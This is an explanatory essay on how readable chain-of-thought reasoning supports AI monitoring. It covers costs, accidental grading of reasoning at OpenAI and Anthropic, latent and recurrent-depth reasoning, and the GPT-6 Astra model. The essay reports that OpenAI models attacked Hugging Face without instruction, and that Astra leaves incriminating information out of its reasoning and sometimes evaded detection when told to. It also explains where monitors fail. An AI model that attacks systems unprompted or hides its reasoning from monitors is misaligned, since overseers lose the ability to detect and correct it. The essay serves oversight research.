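Readable reasoning proved useful in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports a common view that better monitoring of the chains of thought would have let OpenAI step in much sooner.

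But a chain of thought is an incomplete record, as the driving models' unreliable written reasons showed. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write down because the task is too long to do otherwise from reasoning that it only tends to write down. Monitoring is more reliable for the first kind, but some harmful actions take so little reasoning that a model may not need to write it down. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

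In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure the legibility and coverage of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Leading models scored high on both in October 2025. But the measure covers ordinary use, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests with a model that is trying to mislead.

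A developer who finds a gap can ask the model about it. OpenAI found that follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, with most of the benefit coming from the new chain of thought each question produced rather than from the model's direct answer. The developer pays for these questions only when something looks wrong.

### The price of long reasoning

As an invented example, suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per request at 100 tokens a second, and each million tokens costs the company $10. The reasoning then costs five cents per request and keeps the customer waiting for 50 seconds. At ten million requests a day, halving its length would save about $91 million a year and cut the wait to 25 seconds.

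A bigger model can write less because it can do more in each pass. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing the small model needs a "monitorability tax". The amount depends on which models a company compares. The invented example below uses the rule of thumb that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it writes.

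| Option | Parameters | Tokens written | Operations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 200 billion | 2,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 80% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 50 billion | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 80% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 200 billion | 3,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 82% |

A company that spends $10 million a year on the first option would pay $15 million for the second, so the tax is $5 million. But the company could spend that $15 million on the third option and solve more tasks. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for the capability lost by choosing the second option over the third, which is two percentage points in this example.

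OpenAI describes the capability loss as small and the gain in monitorability as larger. But it trained each model only once and measured capability only in maths, science and coding. It also left waiting time out of the comparison. The small model in the example writes six times as much as the large one, so even if it writes three times as fast, it takes twice as long to finish. Customers notice the longer wait, but probably not how easily OpenAI can monitor the model.

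### Training that changes the text

Developers can also train a model to be brief. A simple rule compares several correct answers to the same question and gives each one a bonus that depends on its length n:

bonus = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If the answers take 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, their bonuses are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Training then favours whatever made the first answer short. It might be short because it repeats less, which doesn't hurt the reader, or because it omits a step the reader needed.

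Training a model to reason more briefly seems to make its reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor in some cases but not others. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of rewarding brevity, including one that compares answers within a group, and did not always find this harm. Developers may therefore be able to save some money by shortening the reasoning without losing its value, but they would have to check each time.

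Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no reward for brevity, has harmed monitorability less than researchers feared. OpenAI followed two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose early on and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also treats better monitorability as a by-product of training on problems with checkable answers. But it finds that allowing longer outputs during training can shrink this benefit even when scores improve, and that models are less monitorable on harder tasks. This counts against the argument that hard problems force models to reason in the open, since a model may write more on a hard problem and still leave out the part a monitor needs.

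Models could also drift away from reasoning in legible English. Korbak and colleagues cite older experiments in which this happened when training rewarded only results, and they worry that much larger training runs could have the same effect.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

A developer could grade a model's written reasoning to try to keep it honest, but a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasons may learn to write them while acting on others. The probes that Goodfire uses in training carry a similar risk. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning, even though grading might improve its models. OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* used "monitorability tax" in an earlier sense, to mean the improvement a developer gives up by not grading the reasoning.

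In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. A system it had built to detect such errors found that some of the language models that score answers during training had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm, because the graders gave similar scores with or without the reasoning and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

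OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and finds that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. The remaining doubt comes from the scale of the training. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grades. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, those grades would apply to

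10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that amount of grading is enough to change what a model writes, partly because the true size of the run is commercially sensitive. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or larger amounts of grading did not change several properties of the text. Redwood replies that rarer features, such as an occasional mention of a goal the developer wouldn't want, might be more easily lost. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that this happened.

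Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't depend much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. A company is likely to keep its models' reasoning readable only if it has a use for it.

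Preventing accidental grading of a model's reasoning may not be enough. A habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass from one model to the next when text from the first is reused in training. Training a model to give better final answers can also change the reasoning that leads to them. Redwood thinks either effect could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### Reasoning in activations

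The biggest threat to readable reasoning is a model that doesn't need to write. Coconut, a method from 2024, shows how this could work. An ordinary model turns its last activation into a word and feeds the word back in. Coconut feeds back the activation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes methods of this kind with two formulas:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the model and hₜ is the activation it produces at step t. The function g either leaves the activation unchanged or applies a learned conversion, and the result becomes the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words and gives its answer. Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and replaces more of it with activations at each stage.

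Latent reasoning is attractive because an activation can carry much more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each could hold up to 64,000 bits, although a model would use only part of that. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), current methods typically use about ten latent steps, which makes them much cheaper to run than models that write at length.

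A monitor would then have ten lists of numbers to read instead of several pages of text. Researchers can look for patterns in those numbers, but *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a study of Coconut and a related method called CODI, warns against treating a visible pattern as an account of how the model reached its answer. A developer would again need probes and autoencoders, with their costs and errors.

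### How far Astra has gone

Outsiders know of no leading model that does all its reasoning this way, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be a step in that direction. On September 1, 2026, two days before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in it. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes each token.

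If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token passes through 40 + 80 = 120 layers. The model can then do twice as many steps in a row without writing anything, while the company stores only 60 layers. This gets more performance from a smaller model. It is a much milder change than Coconut's, because the model must still write a token at the end of each pass.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report. According to Hashim, he replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the model OpenAI released in 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Raschka adds that looping does not itself suppress the written steps, and that a company would get the same effect by making an ordinary model bigger.

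Several safety experts told Kahn that they feared the precedent Astra set more than Astra itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* compares the number of loops to a dial that a company could turn up as soon as it faced competitive pressure. If the model in the example ran its 20 repeated layers 40 times instead of four, each token would pass through 840 layers. Training might have to change for the extra loops to help, but a rival could make that change too.

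Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. It asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. It also asked them to document any decision to release a model whose design made its reasoning unreadable. Redwood Research has since proposed a standard measure of how many steps a design allows between written words, so that companies could disclose this without describing the whole model.

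In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally "easy to monitor". Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. Less than a year before the system card, Korbak had given models' difficulty in suppressing information as one of two reasons why monitoring worked.

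This makes some of the card's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be right. But if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it leaves out reasoning that Sol would have written down.

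The looping may not be the main cause. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at managing their own reasoning. Better initial training also lets them solve more problems without writing anything. Pachocki was defending Astra's design at the time, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) later found support for much of this. Better initial training and some design changes both helped models do more without written reasoning, and the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable.

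OpenAI is nevertheless spending more on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors Astra whenever customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost". After the Hugging Face attack, even less informative reasoning text is evidently worth paying to read. Researchers are also trying to make the text itself more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), for example, makes monitorability an explicit goal of training, which will have to avoid teaching models to write what the grader likes.

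### Why customers don't see the text

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its proprietary models from customers since o1-preview, the first reasoning model it released. Pachocki says the main reason is to avoid pressure to grade that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe the same danger. If customers could read the raw reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train its models not to write embarrassing or legally risky passages, and the reasoning would become less useful to the company's own monitors.

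Pachocki's second reason, in a footnote, is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. Reasoning text is especially valuable for this because the final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the chain of thought shows every step towards it. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a rival could buy 5,000 tokens of reasoning on each of 100,000 problems for $5,000. The original developer would have spent far more teaching its model to reason that way.

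Pachocki insists that monitoring was always the bigger priority. Outsiders can't check that, because protecting monitoring and preventing copying both lead to the same product. But the two reasons favour different decisions about who else might see the text. A company worried only about pressure to grade the text could show it to a few outside auditors without much risk, while a company that fears copying has a reason to keep it from anyone who might pass it on.

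Hiding the reasoning text keeps most of its benefits within the company. OpenAI's engineers can read an agent's reasoning for deleting a file, but the customer who owned the file has to rely on the agent's explanation, and OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that such explanations leave things out. Hiding the text also limits outside research. In 2025, OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with that of other companies' models whose full reasoning was accessible, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. Outsiders could not run the same comparison on OpenAI's proprietary models because OpenAI hid their full reasoning.
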